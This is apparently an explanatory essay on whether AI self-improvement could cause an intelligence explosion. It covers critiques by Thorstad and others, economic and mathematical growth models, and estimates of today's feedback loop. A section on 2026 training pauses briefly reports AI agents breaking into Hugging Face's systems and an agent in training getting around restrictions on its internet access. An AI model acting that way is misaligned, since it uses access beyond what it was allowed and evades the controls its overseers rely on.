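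The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a model in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like this are so unlikely at the outset that their proponents need very strong evidence, and that showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough.

He then gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. After adjusting for inflation, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't change this, because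 the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

A single bottleneck can also limit progress. If engineers could make nine tenths of a process instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would run only ten times faster. New hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Chips also face physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes chips harder to cool.

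Thorstad's remaining reason is that computing power has grown much faster than what computers achieve with it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become that much more intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

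He objects to Chalmers that Turing is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that proportionality will hold through dozens of later generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without inventing a computer. And nobody has shown that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was small. These objections seem decisive against the example, though they don't show that proportionality is false.

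Bostrom offers a more detailed argument for Thorstad to assess. In his model, the rate at which intelligence improves equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further improvement takes. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with Moore's law, supposing that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the effort increased enormously, so the history of chips is evidence that recalcitrance rises.

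Bostrom also suggests several ways machines could improve quickly, such as reading the entire Library of Congress or running on faster hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason why they should together cause an explosion. He thinks the further suggestion that one clever software insight might be enough restates the hypothesis instead of supporting it.

If Thorstad is right, an explosion remains possible, but nobody should give it a high probability without much better evidence. He concludes that people would have less reason to pay for preserving their brains in the hope that a superintelligence will revive them, and that the argument that a single AI could suddenly take control of the world would be much less convincing. People who still expected a catastrophe would have to explain how slower and weaker systems could cause one. His argument doesn't imply that AI is about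 to stop improving.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

The chip figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. They found that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, and that research productivity was falling across a wide range of fields. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites their estimate that research productivity in the economy as a whole halves about every 13 years, and treats it as a problem for people who expect AI to transform growth.

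The same chip figures can support the opposite conclusion. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore raised the effort needed to keep up the pace by only about 14%. If chips had done the research, and each doubling had added more than 14% to the research effort, Moore's law would have sped up even though every step was harder than the last.

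The central reply to Thorstad is that smarter machines also get more work done, so progress can speed up even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the one before. In a blog post about his paper, Thorstad wrote that the pace must slow in that case. A commenter under an earlier summary by Nicholas Kruus pointed out that this is a mistake, which the paper itself avoids. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, but also doubles the work the machines do per month. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that takes just under 7. If each doubling instead raises their monthly work by only a quarter, the times are 12, 14.4 and about 17 months.

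*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) measures the returns to research with a quantity called r*. In its model, an explosion occurs if and only if r* is greater than 1. When r* is 1.2, each extra 1% of cumulative research raises the growth rate by 0.2%. When r* is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. The model already includes diminishing returns, which lower r* but don't necessarily take it below 1.

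Chips are a favourable case, though, and they didn't do the research themselves. The cost of developing a new drug has risen greatly, and a new drug doesn't help anyone discover the next one. Whether AI research is more like chip design or drug discovery is an empirical question that neither Thorstad's examples nor the reply to them can settle.

### The argument on the forum

In May 2024, Thorstad debated several critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Summary* (Harris, 2024), a short account of his paper. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, argued from standard economic models that growth could be hyperbolic even if ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most useful work and people can turn extra output into more AI workers. He cited *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which argues that the difficulty of research alone is very unlikely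 to prevent explosive economic growth. According to the paper, even if AI contributed nothing to research, cheap computation could let the number of AI workers grow very quickly.

Thorstad replied that he had listed diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, which proponents needed strong arguments to overcome, and had never called them decisive. He also said that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that growth at a higher but constant rate isn't acceleration. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, saw no real distinction between the two singularities, because economists think technology is the main cause of long-run growth.

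An economy could grow very fast because it had billions of AI workers, even if none were more intelligent than a person. That would not be the explosion Good described, but it would probably change human affairs beyond recognition, so it would be a singularity in the ordinary sense. Owen Cotton-Barratt's proposed definition, that the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade, covers this case. According to Ord, the economic models also make infinite growth look easier than it is, because infinite growth requires the time for each round of self-improvement to fall rapidly towards zero.

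Another commenter, RobertM, argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves. If so, intelligence could improve far beyond the human level. He also asked what evidence, short of an explosion starting, would convince Thorstad. The question is fair, since a sceptic's claim should be testable too. Thorstad partly answers it in his paper by asking for a measure of performance that has grown exponentially.

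### How much do bottlenecks and scales matter?

METR introduced such a measure, the time horizon, the following year. It grew about 3.6-fold a year between 2019 and January 2026, although not every doubling was equally hard. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so even this measure grew a little more slowly than computing power over the whole period, though it has grown faster since 2024.

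Another weakness of Thorstad's evidence from games is that it depends on the choice of scale. The results for chess and Go are linear in Elo points but would be exponential in the odds of winning. Proponents of an explosion still have to choose a scale and defend it, but the study doesn't count against them until they do.

His bottleneck argument is sound, but it limits the size of an explosion more than it rules one out, since even the tenfold speed-up in his example would be enormous. On the forum, the commenter calebp objected that researchers can often work around a shortage, for example by using more computing power to generate data they lack, or by looking for algorithms that learn from less.

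Some delays are harder to avoid, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) describes a simulation in which a more intelligent researcher picks better ideas to test, but each test takes the same time for everyone. When tests were slow, like physical experiments, even a researcher who always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 when each test was 100 times faster. The result follows largely from the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test or combine several into one. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker for purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, though training a large model can still take months.

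*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change what AI systems can do within a short time. This seems right as an assessment of the philosophical arguments, since Thorstad shows that Chalmers and Bostrom didn't establish an explosion and his critics show that he didn't establish a slowdown either.

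### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar case about the study of the mind in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and the more complicated theories they need. They called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to slow research on human intelligence, which they thought programmers would have to understand before they could write software to match it.

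Kurzweil answered that Allen had overestimated the complexity of the brain. The compressed human genome takes up about 50 million bytes, and roughly half of that concerns the brain. This is far too little to specify a hundred trillion connections individually, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns that organise themselves through learning. He concluded that scientists need to understand the patterns rather than every connection.

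The genome does limit the length of the brain's inherited instructions, but short instructions can have results that are very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, for example, and people are still learning how to play well. Neither man foresaw how far developers would get without understanding the brain. Developers trained large neural networks that they still understand poorly, so the brake Allen described didn't stop them. A different brake may stop them later. Walsh suggests that problems could get harder faster than AI improves, and mentions that some people see this happening in theoretical physics.

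### What the evolution of human brains shows

Robin Hanson, the economist who modelled history as a series of growth modes, debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains like a chimpanzee's, but only a few million more to produce ours, which are three to four times as large and similar in design. If intelligence had strongly diminishing returns, this last stage should have taken much longer or achieved much less. Instead it produced a species that builds cities and goes to the moon. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest improvement to an AI's design could bring a similarly large gain in ability.

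Hanson attributed human progress mostly to culture. People can copy one another's discoveries and add to them, which chimpanzees hardly do. Human brains reached about their present size long before farming began, but the population grew extremely slowly for most of the time between. Fast growth came later, when more people shared more ideas. On this view, AI will also improve through many small innovations across many organisations, and no single machine will get far ahead of the rest.

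Yudkowsky replied that culture needs a brain that can use it. A chimpanzee raised among humans doesn't learn physics, so the change in the brain still made the difference. This is a good reply to the claim that culture alone explains human success, but it doesn't explain why cities took so long to appear if better brains were enough.

Hanson's account also exposes a gap in Good's definition. A machine that surpasses any one person doesn't necessarily surpass the combined abilities of the thousands of engineers who built it and the suppliers and earlier inventors they relied on. Operators could reduce this difference in ability by running thousands of copies of the machine.

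The evolutionary evidence suggests that intelligence doesn't level off just above the chimpanzee, but it can't show how strong a self-improvement loop would be, because evolution didn't contain one. As human ancestors became more intelligent, natural selection did not get better at producing intelligence. Yudkowsky recognised this and expected AI to improve faster because it would have such a loop, but he had to argue for the loop separately.

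### Laws and trends

Even if the returns to intelligence are high, an explosion isn't inevitable unless its causes are certain to continue. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against the idea that history follows laws that let us predict its course, and he distinguished laws from trends. A law, such as the law of gravity, holds everywhere and always, while a trend belongs to a particular time and place and lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. A trend that has held for centuries can end within a decade, as the acceleration of population growth did in the 1960s.

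Popper accepted studying trends and predicting that one will continue if certain conditions hold, but he objected to people who forget the conditions. By this standard, Kurzweil's "law" of accelerating returns is a trend, or a collection of trends. It has lasted a long time because people kept paying for better computers and finding ways to build them.

Karl Popper argued that we can't predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge and we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. He was right about the content of discoveries, since anyone who could describe next year's best algorithm in detail would already have it. His argument is less convincing about the rate of discovery. Chip makers predicted for decades how fast transistors would shrink without knowing how they would make them smaller.

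In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, calls the extrapolation that leads to the singularity "simple-minded." He points out that Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it, so the smooth curve reflects the industry's plan as well as what the technology made possible. He also objects to extending the curve to fields without such a plan, such as medicine. A chip that takes more measurements from a drop of blood doesn't help patients much until biologists understand what the measurements mean.

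Nordmann is less persuasive when he argues that progress has slowed. He compares his own life with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. But a list of inventions that mattered to one family has the same problem as Kurzweil's milestones, because someone has to choose what goes on it.

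The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objects more generally that the development of technology is "not an autonomous process". People decide what to build and what to pay for, and he thinks talk of an inevitable singularity hides those decisions and the people responsible for them. He was plainly right about the technology he was describing, but his point would apply less to AI systems that designed their own successors, which is the situation Good had in mind. Until such systems exist, and perhaps afterwards, people will decide how much computing power AI systems get.

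### The training pauses of 2026

AI companies made several such decisions in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this part of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

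OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) quotes the company's plan to pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as their testing and tool use. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

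These pauses are small examples of Chalmers's motivational defeaters, since the companies could have continued training but chose not to. They paused because the models had become capable enough to cause serious trouble. If more capable systems cause more trouble, faster progress will give people more reasons to slow it down. Simple models of self-improvement leave out this feedback.

The pauses don't show that anyone could stop progress for long. A two-week break delays a trend by about two weeks and needn't change its slope. Competition also discourages pausing. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and it said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Chalmers heard the same reasoning years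 earlier, when he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI+. They agreed that it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then develop it first.

### A forecast with conditions

Proponents can accept all of this. Their best reply is that a forecast can be conditional, so the explosion doesn't have to be inevitable. An engineer can predict that a bridge will collapse under a 50-tonne lorry without claiming that anyone will drive one across it. Similarly, Chalmers claims only that AI++ will follow if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Popper would not object to a conditional prediction like this.

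The reply works only if forecasters describe the conditions beforehand. Otherwise they can explain away any failure by saying that a defeater intervened. Von Foerster's forecast had the same weakness. Chalmers's definition of a defeater helps, but his argument is still a weak forecast because it allows centuries for the first step and its comparison with mice gives no way to recognise AI++.

A more testable version might concern a single company. Suppose it leaves nearly all its AI research to AI systems for three years, without pausing or adding staff or computing power. A proponent could predict that its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a given level of ability requires, will double at least four times, each faster than the last. The prediction would fail if the doublings slowed down, and would remain untested if the company stopped the work after six months.

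The proponent would also have to say how likely the conditions are to hold. Someone who gives them a 50% chance of holding, and an explosion a 40% chance if they do, should put the chance that they hold and an explosion follows at 20%. Further pauses in training would be a reason to lower the 50%, and evidence that research was getting harder faster than AI was improving would be a reason to lower the 40%.

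## The mathematics of a self-improvement loop

Whether each doubling of AI efficiency would come sooner than the last depends on how the speed of improvement changes as AI gets better. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff wrote one of the earliest equations for this in 1985. In Ord's retelling, human researchers double the speed of computer chips every two years until AIs take over the research. The AIs' first doubling also takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computers become infinitely fast four years after the AIs take over.

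The model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) is more gradual because it includes a budget. He counts people and machines as one research community. At the community's starting size, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every four years, and a community twice as large doubles it in two. Each year's spending adds machines to the community, and the same money buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. If a year's spending at the starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, Solomonoff calculates that the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. A hundredfold cut in spending delays the date by only about 17 years because falling prices eventually make up for a small budget.

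Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years he thought realistic.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested how much the singularity depends on optimistic assumptions. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, just as a better algorithm and a better circuit multiply each other's benefits. If computers then produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec thought this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Under more modest assumptions, he found that the singularity still occurs if total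 computing power grows as the square of knowledge, but not if the two grow in proportion.

### The power law

Most recent models use a single equation to locate this boundary:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of capability, k sets the initial speed, and p is the feedback exponent. Doubling A multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p. When p is 1, the speed doubles too, so A grows by a constant percentage, which is exponential growth. When p is 0, growth is linear. Between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so growth is hyperbolic. If A starts at 1, the solution is

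A = 1/(1 − k(p − 1)t)^(1/(p − 1))

and A reaches infinity when t = 1/(k(p − 1)). The story about chips corresponds to p = 2 and k = 0.25, which gives four years. The table uses k = 0.5, so that A starts by growing at a rate of 50% a year in every row.

| p | First doubling | Each later doubling | Level after 3 years | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 years | 41% longer than the last | 3.1 | never |
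| 1 | 1.39 years | the same | 4.5 | never |
| 1.01 | 1.38 years | 0.7% shorter | 4.5 | year 200 |
| 1.1 | 1.34 years | 7% shorter | 5.1 | year 20 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 years | 29% shorter | 16 | year 4 |

Near p = 1, a tiny change in the exponent moves the date by decades or centuries. Moravec (2003) writes in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the singularity recedes farther into the future as the exponent approaches 1 but "never actually goes away" until the exponent reaches 1. After three years, an observer would need to measure A to within about 1% to distinguish a singularity in year 200 from none.

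This is a serious problem for any dated forecast. Suppose a researcher estimates p at 1.1, give or take 0.1. The top of that range puts the singularity in year 10, the middle puts it in year 20, and the bottom rules it out. A single range of years can't express this, so the researcher would have to give the probability that p is above 1, and then a range of dates if it is. Von Foerster's population formula and Roodman's output model avoided this problem because their fitted exponents, about 2 and 1.55, were far above 1. Their dates therefore looked precise, but that precision depended on the exponent staying the same.

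Some economists have rejected the equation because it produces an infinity. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes one paper's argument that knowledge can't become infinite at a finite future date and can't have started from zero at a finite past date. In the power law, the first requirement rules out exponents above 1 and the second rules out exponents below 1, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't need to hold for all time. A hyperbola can fit well for years and then fail, just as an exponential can describe bacteria in a dish until they run out of food.

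### Deriving the exponent from research

The power law doesn't explain why p should have any particular value. Economists usually start from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, which includes two obstacles that Solomonoff left out:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is now algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ measures crowding. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 52%, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the team stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts its percentage growth rate by 29%. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, or 0.5 in this example, and percentage growth slows.

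AI changes this by making labour depend on efficiency. If programs twice as efficient need half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power available for research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the power law again, with p = 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the example. Each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 29% because ideas are harder to find and speeds it up by 52% because there are more researchers. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 7%.

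The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call this ratio r, the returns to software research. They describe r > 1 as software improving faster than the growth in research effort needed to keep it improving. In the example, r is 1.2, so research effort that grows by 10% a year sustains efficiency growth of 12% a year. Once AI does the research, a 12% gain in efficiency supplies 12% more labour, which is more than the 10% needed, so progress speeds up.

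r exceeds 1 exactly when p does, but r alone doesn't determine the date of infinity. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but p would be 1.05. With k = 0.5, the date of infinity would move from year 20 to year 40.

The size of λ for AI researchers is open to dispute. Jones's model keeps it at or below 1. But Solomonoff thought that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, while human scientists have to communicate in words. Output could also grow by a factor of less than n if thousands of copies of one program tend to have the same ideas.

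The step L = C × A assumes that AI does all the research and that computing power is needed only to run the AI researchers. Their experiments also require computing power. Eth and Davidson treat this as one of two major obstacles, along with the months it takes to train a new model. They think both can be overcome, since better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

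In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) allow for such bottlenecks with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They add up every route by which efficiency affects its own growth. In the example, the direct route contributes 1 − β = 0.5. The route through AI labour contributes 0.6, because a 1% gain in efficiency increases AI labour by 1%, which raises research output by 0.6%. The total is 1.1, the same as p. If a shortage of experiments cut the 0.6 to 0.4, the total would drop to 0.9 and growth would slow again. They therefore allow for growth spurts, in which the total rises above 1 for a while and then falls back.

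Ord points out that a model in which A is efficiency describes an explosion of labour, with more and more AI researchers who needn't be any more intelligent. He suggests treating the model as a lower limit on what might happen, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. Good had that process in mind, but an equation for it would need a measure of intelligence, and there is no agreed one.

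### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Under the power law, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's forecast is an exception because its mathematics contains no singularity. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), gives two derivations of a double exponential like the one in Ronald Lee's population model.

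In one derivation, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to both existing knowledge and the resources spent on computing, and those resources grow exponentially. Knowledge therefore grows faster than exponentially, but only while spending keeps rising. If spending stopped growing, the equation would give ordinary exponential growth.

The other derivation relies on feedback alone. Kurzweil argues that a network becomes more useful to each member as it grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Applying this to knowledge, W, he gets dW/dt = W + W ln W. Ord examines the simpler equation dA/dt = A log A and says it might apply to AI for a similar reason, because each AI researcher benefits slightly from the work of all the others. If A starts at 2, the solution is 2^(e^t). A is about 1.1 million at time 3 and about 10¹²¹ at time 6, but it is finite at all times.

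Growth at the rate A log A differs from hyperbolic growth in how fast the doubling times shrink. For a singularity, the doubling times must have a finite sum, and approaching zero isn't enough to guarantee that. In the story about chips, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the sum is finite. With A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼, which is too slow for a finite sum. The sum of that series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, but it eventually passes any number.

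In equations of this kind, the gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm in his version brings the singularity back, and Ord accepts that a little crowding among researchers could slow growth to exponential or below. Kurzweil preferred the double exponential partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. This is a weak reason, because a double exponential also exceeds any finite limit, though somewhat later.

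### Loops that take time

In all these equations, an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time, and his main result is that this time determines whether growth can be singular.

Suppose every loop takes six months and raises A to A + A². The corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², gives a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite time. With loops, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after two and a half years. The average doubling time within each loop falls from six months to about 17 days, but A never becomes infinite, because only finitely many loops fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any rule, however fast-growing, as long as loop times stay above some fixed minimum.

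Ord proves that growth in such a model is singular if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many loops fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner must complete infinitely many ever shorter stages. Second, the improvements must add up to infinity. Improvements of constant size, such as adding 1 to A in every loop, meet this second condition.

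Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If loop n takes 1/n months, the total time has no limit, so there is no singularity even if every loop multiplies A by an astronomical factor. If loop n instead takes 1/n^1.01 months, the total time is about 101 months, and a singularity follows even if the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

Suppose A doubles in every loop, and the loops take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. The table compares this with a case where the loops shorten in the same way but have a minimum generation time of one month.

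| Loop | A afterwards | Finished, with no minimum | Finished, with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | month 6 | month 6 |
| 2 | 4 | month 9 | month 9 |
| 3 | 8 | month 10.5 | month 10.5 |
| 4 | 16 | month 11.25 | month 11.5 |
| 5 | 32 | month 11.6 | month 12.5 |
| 16 | 65,536 | just before month 12 | month 23.5 |

Without the minimum, A reaches infinity in month 12. With it, growth eventually becomes exponential, with A doubling every month. After two years A is 65,536, compared with 16 if every loop had taken six months.

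Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each loop can take. Some loops already take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that manages its own work, but they affect only a small part of AI research and would soon run out of improvements. Designing better pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Eth and Davidson reply that training runs will get faster, but this would remove the minimum only if training runs could get faster without limit, which Eth and Davidson don't claim.

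A continuous equation is a reasonable approximation as long as A takes much longer to double than a loop takes to complete. With p = 1.5 and k = 0.5, the predicted doubling time falls to three months when A is about 22, a little over three years after the start. If each loop also takes three months, the approximation fails at about that point, and its prediction that A becomes infinite ten months later has no basis.

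### Phases and ceilings

Ord combines these limits into four phases that an intelligence explosion might go through. At first only people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time shrinks and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time stops shrinking, growth becomes exponential again, but at a machine's pace. Finally capability approaches a ceiling, which makes the whole curve closer to a logistic. A hyperbola could therefore fit the second phase very well but give a completely wrong forecast of the third.

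Ord lists several possible ceilings on self-improvement. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Another is how much intelligence a given amount of matter and energy can support. Our solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow. Sandberg adds that the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is slower than exponential growth. Silicon chips, neural networks, or gaps in the data could impose much lower ceilings. Weaknesses in the AI that started the process might also stall progress before it reaches any of these.

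An explosion may therefore end far below the perfect reasoner that some writers imagine, and two explosions may end at different levels. But a low ceiling on speed doesn't imply a low ceiling on capability. In the example with a one-month minimum, A can still grow a millionfold if its own ceiling is high enough.

### Why early returns can't settle the question

In the table of loops, the two histories are identical until month 10.5. An observer with perfect measurements up to then would have seen three doublings, each taking half as long as the last, but could not have known whether the fifth loop would take 11 days or a month. A later change in either direction can outweigh any finite run of results, so whether growth is singular depends on the loop's entire future.

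Growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic, though a reader of the economic models might conclude otherwise. In Ord's example, capability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite.

Measuring the exponent is still somewhat useful. Ord counts an exponent above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as evidence against it. Evidence about how much further the generation time could fall would be at least as useful.

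### A reproduction number for AI

In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people that one infected person infects, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χa/σ

The gain, a, is how strongly better AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. A fraction of that gain, χ (chi), survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75.

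When R is above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. When R is below 1, the effect fades. In Burtsev's basic model, adding chips or staff makes progress faster but doesn't change R, because it increases the feedback and the difficulty of further improvement equally. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that R is above 1. However much research a company does, the effect of an extra improvement grows at a rate of at most ln R divided by the cycle length. With R = 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double.

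Burtsev illustrates this with a research field that gets steadily harder as it approaches a fixed frontier. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the frontier and superintelligence 80% of the way. The table shows how the results depend on the gain, with peak values of R calculated from his formula.

| Gain (a) | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
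| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the 24 years to match expert surveys and chose the other values to produce different kinds of behaviour, so these figures are not forecasts. But the table shows that feedback can save decades even when R never gets near 1. In the row with a gain of 3, R is above 1 only between about 11% and 30% of the way to the frontier, and has fallen to about 0.75 by the time AGI arrives. In this model, R stays above 1 only temporarily, and the point where it crosses 1 isn't tied to any particular level of intelligence.

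Several companies can also pass the threshold together even if none does alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's published research and tools. The combined number is 1.1, which measurements inside one company could miss.

Burtsev's threshold is closely related to the one in Jones's model. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale. If we undo the logarithm, ignore the delay and hold the other quantities constant, his equation becomes the power law, with χa in place of λ and σ in place of β. R is then λ/β, the ratio that Eth and Davidson call r. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a similar condition. In all of these models, progress can speed up on its own only if the speedup in research from better AI outweighs the increasing difficulty of research.

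The models also agree that capability can become infinite at a finite date only when the equations leave out a fixed delay in the loop. With that delay, a constant R above 1 in Burtsev's model makes the logarithm of capability grow exponentially at most, so capability itself grows no faster than a double exponential, as in the example of A + A² with six-month loops. Forecasters can use any of the models to predict that progress will accelerate, but to predict how far it will go, they also need a minimum generation time and a ceiling, neither of which the equations provide.

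## Measuring how strong the loop is today

An equation for self-improvement shows what would make progress accelerate, but AI companies keep private most of the data needed to measure its terms. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from public figures. They concluded that the loop is probably too weak to speed up on its own, though it has been getting stronger.

The test was for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stay fixed. Automation alone doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' abilities. In principle, the acceleration could also become self-sustaining while people still did much of the work.

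### Once around the loop

Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power. That model adds to research effort, which combines the work of people and AI systems with the experiments they run. Extra research effort then produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of these three steps, and a product above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

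The estimate of how algorithmic progress affects capability uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across many models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. Applying this rate to algorithms assumes that doubling their efficiency raises the score as much as doubling compute.

For the step from research effort to algorithms, they compare growth rates. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio of their growth rates, which Eth and Davidson call r, is 1. This means that after each 1% gain in efficiency, it takes 1% more effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

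Nobody has measured how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much it would have to add. Each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15% (1/6.5 is about 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

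A 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 of a point to the ECI score. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by 1%, which is just enough to offset the extra difficulty. If each point raises effort by 9%, the increase is 0.6%, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

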